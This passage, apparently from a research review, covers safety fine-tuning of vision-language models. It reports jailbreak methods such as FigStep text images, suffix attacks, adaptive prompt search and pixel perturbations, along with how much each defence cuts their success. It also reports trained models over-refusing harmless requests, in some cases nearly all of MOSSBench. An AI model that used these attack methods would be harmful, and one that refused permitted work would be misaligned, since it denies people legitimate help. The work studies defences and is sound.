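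| Harmless text requests (XSTest) | 91.20 | 80.80 | 82.40 |

VLGuard's test set pairs 558 harmless images with harmful instructions. The original model followed 488 of these instructions, and the post-hoc model followed five. Of the 442 harmful images, the original model responded to 321 and the post-hoc model responded to one. Results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA were similar.

MiniGPT-v2 improved less. Post-hoc training reduced the share of harmful images it responded to from 87.33% to 12.37%. It received one pass of this training instead of three, but its response rate after mixed training was similar, at 10.18%, so a lack of training is probably not the whole reason.

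The training did more than restore refusals that LLaVA had lost. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, itself had poor resistance to the suffix attack, which succeeded 69.42% of the time. The post-hoc model also did better than Vicuna on both halves of XSTest, answering fewer of the harmful requests (6.00% against 9.50%) and more of the harmless ones (80.80% against 74.00%).

The model was still most vulnerable to the suffix attack, which uses no image. This may be partly because VLGuard contains only examples with images.

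### What the near-zero rates establish

FigStep's images are not part of VLGuard, so the drop to zero is a case of transfer, though not a distant one. Memes and advertisements make up 800 of the 2,000 training images, and many contain words, so the model had already been trained on refusals that depended on text inside an image.

None of the 500 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is very likely below 0.6% for similar requests with the same kind of picture and the same way of generating answers. Always taking the most likely token produces a refusal even if refusing is only slightly more probable than complying, so a rate of zero with this method is weak evidence of a low jailbreak probability when a model samples its answers.

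The refusal-phrase rule is a concern because the training teaches the model to write the exact phrases the rule looks for. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes that the list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in a helpful answer. A harmful answer containing them could therefore be counted as a refusal. This seems not to have mattered for FigStep and the suffix attack. Zong and colleagues scored the same answers with Llama Guard and got 0.00% and 13.15%, almost the same as with the phrase rule.

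The evaluation did not include harmless text in FigStep's layout. A model that refuses because of what the text says would score zero, but so would a model that refuses any image with that layout. Only the first would help someone who photographs a page of ordinary notes.

An attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded much more often than the fixed tests suggest. Zong and colleagues ran Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a second language model keeps revising a written request, and used Llama Guard as the judge. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% after post-hoc training and 20% after mixed training. It also needed more queries on average after training, about 21 instead of 16. Images optimised against the fine-tuned models still raised their rate of toxic output, and later researchers reworded questions to get VLGuard-trained models to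 answer them.

The near-zero rates thus show that a few thousand examples can make a model refuse familiar, openly harmful inputs by default. This was useful to know in 2024, because all ten vision-language models that Zong and colleagues tested answered such inputs at high rates. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion, because a modest automated search had a 34% success rate.

### How much safety data, and of what kind

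Zong and colleagues varied the training data to find out which parts mattered. They say they used LoRA for these experiments, but their figures for the standard mixture exactly match those for full fine-tuning, so it is unclear which method produced them.

In the first experiment, the number of safety examples ranged from 100 to 2,000 while the ordinary data stayed the same. A small number was enough to stop the model from answering most plainly worded harmful requests. Resistance to the suffix attack kept improving with more examples, and the model still answered most of the harmless XSTest requests.

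To test whether refusals extend to new kinds of harm, researchers trained a model on 500 examples with everything related to privacy removed. The model still refused all the privacy images in the test set. This result is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one category with only 69 test images. The score also counts only refusals of harmful images, so a model that had learned to refuse photographs of people in general would also score perfectly. Ruling this out would have required harmless questions about similar photographs.

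Text-only safety data worked well on text but poorly on images. When the model was trained on an existing set of written refusals instead of VLGuard, the suffix attack succeeded 8.90% of the time, down from 13.08%. FigStep still succeeded 87.00% of the time, and the model still followed 85.13% of harmful instructions about harmless images.

That last figure is surprising because those instructions are themselves text. The picture may have kept the new refusals from taking effect, as Guo and colleagues' account would predict. But the two datasets also cover different harms. Many of VLGuard's instructions concern personal details or professional advice, and a model that has learned to refuse bomb-making questions may not have learned to refuse those. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

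In Zong and colleagues' tests on VLGuard, training on text-only data reduced responses to harmful images from 72.62% to 56.57%, even though the training included no harmful images. They nonetheless conclude that text-only data failed to improve safety on the benchmark.

### Keeping ordinary answers

The 5,000 ordinary examples were essential. When Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone, the model refused every harmful XSTest request, but it answered only 104 of the 250 harmless ones, down from 228 before the training. A typical question it refused was how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Adding the ordinary examples raised the number of harmless requests it answered to 202.

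VLGuard already contains about 1,000 ordinary answers, but they all concern pictures, whereas XSTest consists of text. This probably explains why 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, worked as well as 5,000 from LLaVA's training data, restoring the rate to 81.10%. Because XSTest contains no pictures, it also cannot measure whether the model still answers harmless questions about alarming pictures.

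The usual tests of ability did not detect this over-refusal. The average score on two visual question-answering benchmarks was 61.42 for the original model and 61.57 after training on VLGuard alone. Those benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so a model's score on them can hold steady even if it refuses more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. Xu and colleagues' result on MiniGPT-4 has the same weakness, because the main evidence that the model had stayed useful was a steady MM-Vet score.

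Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They used 30 inputs from each part of the VLGuard test set.

| Comparisons won by the fine-tuned model (%), post-hoc / mixed | Harmless image and question | Harmful instruction, harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55 / 50 | 93 / 93 | 97 / 97 |
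| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 / 42 | 93 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 52 / 47 | 77 / 90 | 87 / 90 |

On harmful inputs, people clearly preferred the fine-tuned models, so the phrase rule does not account for all of the fall in attack success. On harmless inputs they had no consistent preference, which Zong and colleagues take as evidence that quality did not suffer. With 30 inputs, each percentage could be off by up to about 18 points, so a moderate decline in quality could easily have gone unnoticed, although a collapse would have been visible.

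### Replications on newer models

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct replication. They applied VLGuard training to four models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response complied with the harmful request. VLGuard was a baseline for their own method, so they had no particular reason to maximise its performance.

| Attack success before and after (%) | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | Harmless questions refused after training |
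|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.40 → 8.80 | 62.26 → 20.48 | 65.47 → 42.64 | 12.65 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 42.60 → 6.40 | 48.63 → 16.85 | 54.34 → 34.53 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.60 → 4.80 | 42.26 → 12.56 | 48.49 → 30.57 | 10.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.40 → 3.80 | 38.63 → 10.83 | 45.28 → 28.49 | 8.95 |

The method still works on newer models, and how well it works depends mostly on the attack. FigStep's success rate fell by 85% to 89% of its original value on every model. The success rate of SPA-VL attacks, where the harm often lies in how the question relates to the picture, fell by only 35% to 37%. More than a quarter of those attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B.

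LLaVA-1.5-7B did not reach zero on FigStep this time, but the judge was different and details of the training may have been too. Results on SPA-VL vary even more between research groups. *GuardAlign* (2026) reports 12.96% unsafe responses from a LLaVA-1.5-7B with post-hoc safety training, compared with 42.64% in the table. The reductions within one study are therefore more informative than any final rate.

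In a smaller experiment in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025), the effect of training also depended on the attack. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse text shown in images cut that attack's success rate from 48% to 2%, but another kind of image-based attack still succeeded 30% to 32% of the time.

Trained models can refuse harmless requests far more often than the 9% to 13% in the table. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, trained two Qwen3-VL models that write out their reasoning before answering. The 4-billion-parameter model's average safety score over three jailbreak tests (higher is better) rose from 90.60 to 96.86. Its refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that can look risky, rose from 27.00% to 98.33%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives their refusal rates for the 8-billion-parameter model as 21.0% before training and 95.0% after.

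A gain of six points hardly justifies a model that refuses nearly everything on MOSSBench. The original model was already fairly safe by these tests, so training had little room to improve its safety and could make it much less useful. LLaVA-1.5 had started out much less safe, so it had more to gain and less usefulness to lose.

The difference between 9% and 95% comes partly from the questions. Yang, Yang and colleagues counted refusals on MM-Vet's ordinary tasks, whereas MOSSBench uses questions that are most likely to cause over-refusal. Zong and colleagues saw the same contrast between their visual benchmarks and XSTest. Their experiment also suggests a cause of over-refusal, since LLaVA refused harmless requests too after training on VLGuard without enough ordinary examples.

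Ordinary examples do not fully prevent over-refusal, however. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) followed the original recipe on InternVL2-8B, with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data, and still found the model over-defensive and noticeably less helpful. The outcome seems to depend on the whole training mixture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that its own refusal training raised refusals of harmful requests on one test set from 45.7% to 79.9%, with what it describes as a modest rise in over-refusal.

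The worst result comes from conversations with no harmful requests. For *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 195 everyday exchanges in which an earlier step makes the next one dangerous, such as cutting salad on a board that has just held raw chicken. A model passes on safety only if it addresses that specific hazard, so a general warning or a bare refusal fails. Claude Opus 5.5 judged safety and helpfulness separately. *DailySafe* describes training on the full VLGuard set and mentions no added ordinary examples.

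VLGuard training made Qwen3-VL-8B less safe and less helpful. In the version without written reasoning, the share of conversations it handled safely fell from 2.91% to 1.88%, and the share in which it was helpful fell from 3.93% to 0.34%. In the reasoning version, safety fell from 6.15% to 1.20% and helpfulness from 8.38% to 0.34%. Both versions scored so low before training that the drop in safety without reasoning amounts to only six conversations over three runs. The drop in helpfulness is clearer, from 49 conversations to two in the reasoning version.

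Training on VLGuard was unlikely to teach the models to handle these conversations better, because its answers either refuse a request or simply carry it out. These conversations require helping with the task while changing the one unsafe step.

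## Training on preferences and on safety reasoning

A model trained to copy VLGuard's fixed answers learns little about why one response is better than another. Researchers have tried two training methods that provide more information. Preference optimisation uses two answers to each input, one better than the other. Safety-reasoning training uses one answer per input, but that answer includes reasoning about what the picture and request mean together, followed by a refusal, a warning or help.

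### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models in 2023. Each training example has an input $x$ (here a picture and a request), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

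Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a small constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

For example, a harmful request might have two answers, a refusal (preferred) and a set of instructions (rejected), with $\beta = 0.1$. The starting model might give the refusal a log-probability of −60 and the instructions −50, so the instructions are more likely. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training raises the refusal to −55 and lowers the instructions to −65, the difference between the log-ratios is $5 - (-15) = 20$ and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. The refusal is now more likely, and the weight on this pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, about a quarter of its original value.

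The loss would be the same if the refusal had fallen to −65 and the instructions to −75, because it depends only on the difference between the two. Both answers would then be less likely and other answers more likely, but the loss on this pair does not depend on whether those other answers are harmful. DPO therefore does not directly minimise the jailbreak probability that Xu and colleagues defined, which covers every harmful answer the model might give.

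An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses preferences in two stages. A separate reward model first learns from the pairs to give better answers higher scores. The main model then writes answers, and training raises their expected score. This takes more computation, but it trains the model on its own answers.

### SPA-VL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to vision-language models in *SPA-VL*. Their training set has 93,258 preference pairs on about 31,900 images and covers 53 kinds of harm. Gemini wrote three prompts for each image, and twelve models supplied the answers. The researchers used a safety classifier to sort the answers into groups, drew two answers from different groups, and had GPT-4V choose the better one, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together.

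The preferences only partly reflect safety. The classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe, and only 42.2% of the rejected ones. By that measure, more than half of the rejected answers were safe and were rejected for some other reason, such as being less useful. The preferred answers are also about a fifth longer on average, so a model could learn to favour longer answers as a shortcut.

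Zhang and colleagues trained the projection layer and language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the image encoder unchanged. They varied the number of pairs and measured attack success on MM-SafetyBench and on AdvBench's written requests, to which they added a fixed phrase to encourage compliance.

| Attack success (%) by number of pairs | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
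| MM-SafetyBench, DPO | 20.54 | 19.94 | 18.75 | 4.46 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| MM-SafetyBench, PPO | 20.54 | 19.94 | 18.75 | 10.27 | 4.32 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| AdvBench with added phrase, DPO | 99.81 | 99.62 | 96.73 | 40.00 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench with added phrase, PPO | 99.81 | 98.85 | 98.46 | 85.77 | 17.50 | 3.27 | 2.12 |

The MM-SafetyBench percentages are consistent with a test of 672 inputs, 168 in each of four formats. If so, the best DPO model gave four unsafe answers and the best PPO model gave three, a difference too small to rank them. Training on a thousand preference pairs hardly changed anything, whereas training the same model on VLGuard's 3,000 examples reduced FigStep's success rate to zero. The tests differ, but preference training seems to need more data.

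The AdvBench baseline looks odd. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA answered 98.08% of the requests without the added phrase, while Zong and colleagues had measured 6.45%. The two groups judged success differently, but Zong's refusal-phrase rule tends to count too many successes, so it can hardly explain such a low figure. They probably also prompted the model differently, and the fall from 98% to zero may be partly due to an unusually weak starting point.

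Both methods cut unsafe answers from 44.15% to zero on HarmEval, a set of 265 questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the same 53 kinds of harm. DPO also lowered the MM-SafetyBench average on two other base models, from 14.29% to 1.64% on QwenVL-Chat-7B and from 16.22% to 1.04% on InternLM-XComposer-7B.

Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss on common multimodal benchmarks. Their DPO model's score on a set of requests for help rose from 51% with 100 training pairs to 70% with 90,000. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and safety together, so a safer answer could win without being more useful.

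### Harm as a constraint

A single preference cannot record that one answer is safer and the other more helpful, so Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, collected separate judgments of safety and helpfulness. They also wanted data in which the images matter more. Removing the images from SPA-VL's test lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL-7B only from 10.8% to 4.0%, while removing them from BeaverTails-V, the dataset they built, lowered it from 27.6% to 3.6%.

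BeaverTails-V has answers to about 32,000 prompts, with one preference for helpfulness and another for safety. From these Ji and colleagues trained a reward model $R$, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model $C$, which gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The aim is to maximise the average reward while keeping $C \leq 0$. They turn this into

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

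where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's answers, and $\lambda$ is the price of harm. Training adjusts the price as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\nu_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b))\big)$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a threshold $b$ of 0, an average cost of 2 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, and an average cost of −1 lowers it by 0.1. The penalty for harm therefore rises while the model is unsafe and falls once it is safe, so training can then focus on improving helpfulness. The cap $\nu_{\max}$ was added for a practical reason: the model could collapse without it.

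As written, the constraint applies to every answer, but $\lambda$ depends on the average cost, so many safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The accuracy of the cost model, $C$, also limits how well the constraint works. With 30,000 preference pairs, $C$ put answers on the correct side of zero 89.7% of the time. It also needed more data than the reward model. After 5,000 examples, $C$ identified the preferred answer in 54.5% of pairs, compared with 82.2% for the reward model.

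GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of its base model. A win rate of 0.5 means no change.

| Win rate against the base model, safety / helpfulness | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | VLGuard | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.579 / 0.770 | 0.720 / 0.774 | 0.620 / 0.613 | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.611 / 0.814 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.689 / 0.720 | 0.780 / 0.578 | 0.683 / 0.626 | 0.780 / 0.873 | 0.605 / 0.850 |
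| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.580 / 0.630 | 0.705 / 0.704 | 0.684 / 0.679 | 0.832 / 0.722 | 0.534 / 0.622 |

The method's main achievement is that it improved both helpfulness and safety in every cell, but it did not produce the safest models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on the safety preferences alone had a higher safety win rate than the method on all five tests, reaching 0.793 on BeaverTails-V. DPO on the helpfulness preferences alone scored 0.235 for safety on BeaverTails-V, well below the untrained model.

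Ji and colleagues report a 34.2% gain in safety and a 34.3% gain in helpfulness. These figures do not measure reductions in attack success. The helpfulness figure matches LLaVA-1.6's average helpfulness win rate of 0.671, which is about 34% above 0.5. A win rate measures how often a model's answers are judged better than another's, so a model can win most comparisons while many of its answers remain harmful.

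### Danger spread across two images

Preference training ranks whole answers, whereas Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, changed what a good answer contains. They had found that after training on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 42% of harmless questions and InternVL2.5-8B refused 49% even when the accompanying picture was plain white, so the models had learned to treat pictures in general as a sign of risk.

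The Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), published at ICLR 2026, has about 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test items. Each test item combines a neutrally worded question with two pictures, and the danger lies in how the pictures relate. For example, a camera and a bedroom can together imply illegal surveillance. The pictures contain something openly unsafe in the 1,675 easy items but not in the 510 hard ones. Unlike the test questions, the training questions reveal dangerous intent in their wording.

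InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger model than the ones being trained, wrote the training answers. Its instructions were to identify what each picture shows, reason about the risk the request creates when combined with the pictures, and then respond safely. One fine-tuned model answered in this style when given pictures of a candle and a burning room with a question connecting the two. It described both pictures, warned that using a candle this way could kill someone, and gave advice on fire safety.

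Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary question-and-answer examples and fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers on MIS and Llama Guard 3 to judge those on the other three jailbreak tests.

| InternVL2.5-8B (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MIS easy | 80.12 | 0.24 |
| Attack success, MIS hard | 84.51 | 0.20 |
| Attack success, MIS with real photographs (100 items) | 76.00 | 0.00 |
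| Attack success, FigStep | 38.80 | 0.60 |
| Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | 15.58 | 0.54 |
| Attack success, JailbreakV | 18.57 | 3.21 |
| Harmless requests refused, MOSSBench | 5.67 | 20.33 |
| Average accuracy, five general benchmarks | 60.47 | 61.30 |

The near-zero MIS rates amount to four unsafe answers on the easy items and one on the hard ones. But MIS has no harmless image pairs, so a model that warned about every pair would score just as well. The rise on MOSSBench shows some over-refusal, though far less than the 87.33% that Ding and colleagues measured after VLGuard training on the same model.

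The average gain of 0.83 percentage points on general benchmarks is unusual for safety training. About two-thirds of it comes from MuirBench, a test of understanding several images, where accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The 500 ordinary examples seem to have caused the gain, since without them the average was 60.53, almost exactly the original score. Adding the same 500 to a version of VLGuard with reasoning answers raised its average by 1.6 points. Three other models trained on MIS gained between 0.4 and 0.7 points, so the effect is probably real. But Ding and colleagues attribute more of the gain to safety reasoning than their comparison supports. Training on reasoning answers did avoid the loss of ability seen with VLGuard.

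### Models that already reason

Some models write out a chain of thought before every answer. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often on most of these models than on the models they were built from, by 11.5 points on average. For example, R1-Onevision gave harmful answers to 79.57% of MM-SafetyBench, compared with 66.49% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

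Lou and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write safety reasoning for 4,394 examples from VLGuard and SPA-VL, 977 of them harmless. DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so another model first described each one in words. DeepSeek-R1 then received the description, the request, the existing answer and written safety rules for that kind of harm. A second model and human annotators filtered the results, discarding cases where the reasoning and the answer disagreed.

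They then fine-tuned two reasoning models with LoRA and compared their data with three earlier sets. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Attack success (%) | Before | VLGuard | SPA-VL (with DPO) | MIS | Think in Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, FigStep | 72.20 | 36.60 | 30.00 | 68.00 | 15.80 |
| R1-Onevision, MM-SafetyBench | 79.57 | 27.21 | 35.30 | 46.02 | 21.79 |
| LLaVA-CoT, FigStep | 84.80 | 62.60 | 41.80 | 59.60 | 12.20 |
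| LLaVA-CoT, MM-SafetyBench | 72.26 | 14.76 | 43.63 | 45.48 | 8.87 |

The MIS column suggests that a dataset should not be judged by its results on one model. Training on MIS cut FigStep's success rate to 0.60% on InternVL2.5-8B, but R1-Onevision still gave harmful answers 68% of the time after training on it. The two tests also used different judges and types of fine-tuning, and MIS answers lack the separate thinking stage that reasoning models such as R1-Onevision use.

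Lou and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately on FigStep. Before training, 42.8% of R1-Onevision's responses were unsafe in both parts, and afterwards 0.2% were. But in another 15.6% of cases, the trained model reasoned safely and then gave a harmful answer. Nearly all the remaining failures of both R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT were of this kind.

The data also sharply increased over-refusal. When Rong and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the model's refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests rose from 27.00% to 68.67%.

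### Rewarding correct judgments

Rong and colleagues' own method, SafeGRPO, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, replaces the written example with a reward. It uses group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several responses to one input and learns from how they compare. Response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

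where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The rewards come from fixed rules. For 3,000 image-and-text pairs, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, GPT-5 labelled the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. Rong and colleagues discarded the uncertain cases. The model must state its own three labels while reasoning, and its reward is

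$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}\big)$$

Both parts, $R_{\text{tag}}$ and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$, are zero if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is then 1 if the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

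Suppose a harmless request gets eight responses, all in the right format. Four get every label right and answer the question, earning a reward of 1. Two get the labels right but refuse, earning 0.5, and two wrongly label the combination unsafe, earning 0. The mean reward is 0.625, and the advantages are about +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training therefore discourages needless refusals, which training only on refusal examples cannot do.

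When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This makes the method less effective against rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one such response only about 8% of the time.

On Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the average safety score over three jailbreak tests rose from 90.60 to 99.21, and refusals on MOSSBench fell slightly, to 24.33%. Rong and colleagues report that general capabilities did not decline. No other training method they compared on this model improved safety without making the model refuse many more harmless requests.

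The tests are close to the training data, which includes VLGuard examples and 300 pictures of harmful text. The reward function identifies refusals by keywords such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe", so a helpful answer could lose half its reward for including a safety warning, and a harmful answer with an apology could earn full reward. The published results do not suggest that the model exploited this widely, but a test that uses the same keywords would not detect it.

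### Loss, data or reasoning text

These methods change several things at once, so their headline results cannot show which change helped. Ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, give a better idea of which changes helped.

Zhang and colleagues varied which models wrote the answers while keeping the DPO loss and the number of pairs (about 10,000) the same. With answers from the three safest models, AdvBench requests with the added phrase succeeded 65.38% of the time. With answers from the five least safe models the rate was 60.77%, and with all twelve it was 6.54%. They conclude that the model needs training on both good and bad answers. Changing the answers made a far larger difference than replacing DPO with PPO, which gave a rate of 17.50% with the same amount of data.

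Ji and colleagues tested the effect of the loss on Qwen2-VL-7B by comparing their adjustable weight on harm, $\lambda$, with a fixed one. When $\lambda$ was fixed, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When it was adjustable, the win rates for safety and helpfulness both ended near 70% whatever the starting value. The loss therefore matters for balancing safety and helpfulness, even though a simpler loss can reach higher safety scores.

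Ding and colleagues ran the most informative ablation. In one version, they kept the MIS inputs but had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to open with an apology. In another, they kept the reasoning but replaced the two-picture inputs with explicit written questions. They tested all versions on MSSBench, which asks the same innocent question about two pictures, one where helping is fine and one where the question calls for a warning.

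| InternVL2.5-8B (%) | Original | Full MIS training | Answers open with an apology | Text-only inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MIS hard | 84.51 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 40.39 |
| MSSBench, safe situations handled correctly | 99.67 | 87.67 | 43.67 | 99.00 |
| MSSBench, unsafe situations handled correctly | 3.00 | 40.00 | 72.67 | 14.67 |
| Average accuracy, five general benchmarks | 60.47 | 61.30 | 59.86 | 60.53 |

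The version with apologies had an attack success rate of zero, so the low rate does not depend on the original style of reasoning, though it does depend on having pictures in the training data. The model trained on the original answers was more willing to help and handled twice as many safe situations correctly. The true figure may be higher, because MSSBench can mark a helpful answer wrong for including a warning.

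It is less clear that the reasoning made the model better at telling the two situations apart. A model that always helps, or always warns, would average 50% over the two MSSBench rows. The original model averages 51.3%, the version with apologies 58.2% and the full version 63.8%, which is a modest improvement. When Ding and colleagues gave VLGuard's harmful examples reasoning answers and trained the same model on them, the average barely moved (61.8% with the old answers and 61.9% with the new ones), and on Qwen2-VL-7B it fell from 63.2% to 57.1%. In both cases the new answers mostly made the model less cautious rather than better at distinguishing the two situations.

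Prompting the model to reason, without training it, did not help much either. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step raised the success rate of attacks against it on the easy MIS items from 90.03% to 95.88%. Telling it to check safety first lowered the rate only to 70.57%, compared with 1.67% after MIS training.

Lou and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their training examples and kept only the final answers. FigStep's success rate on R1-Onevision was then 20.80%, compared with 15.80% for the full data and 72.20% before training, so training on answers alone achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction. The reasoning mattered more on LLaVA-CoT, where the rate was 28.60% without it and 12.20% with it. On MM-SafetyBench, both models did better without the reasoning, which sometimes led them to classify a harmful input as neutral. However, models trained on answers alone often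 gave only a short refusal, which was less useful.

Most of the fall in attack success therefore seems to come from the choice of inputs and answers. There is less evidence about the effect of the training loss. Lou and colleagues' ordinary supervised training beat DPO on SPA-VL in all four comparisons, but the two methods used different data. SafeGRPO refused far fewer harmless requests than the model trained on Lou and colleagues' examples, which suggests that written reasoning alone does not prevent over-refusal. However, those two models also differ in their examples, labels and loss. Comparing SafeGRPO with supervised training on the same 3,000 pairs, with correct reasoning and answers written out, would show how much the reward contributes.

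## Training on altered images, and transfer to unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far train on largely unaltered pictures. Adversarial training instead searches for changes that cause a jailbreak, as a pixel attack does, and teaches the model to refuse despite them. Adding random noise to the training pictures is an alternative that takes less compute. The range of attacks either method protects against depends on which changes the training covered, and a fair test has to let the attacker search again after training.

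### The two-level objective

For harmful requests, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,q,r)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log P_\theta(r \mid I+\delta,\, q)\Big]$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the request, $r$ a refusal and $\delta$ a change to the pixels. The inner step holds the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and looks for the allowed change that most raises the loss, which is the change that makes the refusal least likely. The outer step then updates the parameters to make the refusal likely again. Training alternates between the two because a change that defeats the old parameters may do little to the new ones. A separate loss on ordinary examples keeps the model answering harmless questions.

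The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ limits how much any colour value in the picture may change. These values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows each to move by at most eight levels, a change that is hard to see. LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, with 338,688 colour values. No search can try every combination, so the inner step follows the gradient for a limited number of updates and uses the altered picture it reaches. The model learns to resist changes of that kind, but it may still fail on others within the bound.

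The objective also does not cover image changes larger than the bound. FigStep's dark letters on a light background change pixel values by up to 255 levels. The attack works because the image encoder reads the words correctly, and making the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes does not obviously prevent that.

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with an adversarially trained image encoder and found that FigStep's success rate fell only from 36% to 34%. Training the encoder this way cut the rate from 32% to 4% on mPLUG-Owl2, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 65.0% to 58.4%, so the encoder may simply have become worse at reading text in images.

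### Random noise instead of a search

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, published in April 2025, replaces the inner search with Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a random amount. The worst case in the objective becomes an average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,q,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[-\log P_\theta(a \mid I+n,\, q)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the noise and $a$ is the right answer, which may be a refusal or ordinary help. Drawing noise takes almost no computation, whereas every step of a search requires another pass through the model.

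The training set, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. Of the safety examples, 1,000 come from VLGuard and 1,000 from a text-only safety set. The researchers paired 500 of the text-only examples with random photographs so the model would also see harmful requests unrelated to the picture. GPT-4V rewrote the general answers, many of which had been too short to learn much from.

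The researchers added noise to a training image 70% of the time, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. Training for three passes over the data took about three hours on one A100 GPU. They applied LoRA to only the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, and also trained the projection layer for MiniGPT-4.

Training only the encoder has the same limitation as Xu and colleagues' method, discussed above. It also means that LLaVA and InternVL2 could learn nothing from the 500 examples left without a picture, unless the training code supplied a blank image.

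For the safety test, the researchers gave each model a picture and 1,200 prompts likely to draw out toxic language. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic classifier scored the response above 0.5 for any kind of toxicity. They sampled at temperature 1 and averaged three runs. The test measures offensive language more than help with dangerous tasks, so its attack success rates are not comparable with those on FigStep. They measured helpfulness with MM-Vet.

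| | MM-Vet score, clean image | Toxic responses (%), clean image | Toxic responses (%), noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| with VLGuard | 42.9 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.0 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| with VLGuard | 28.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
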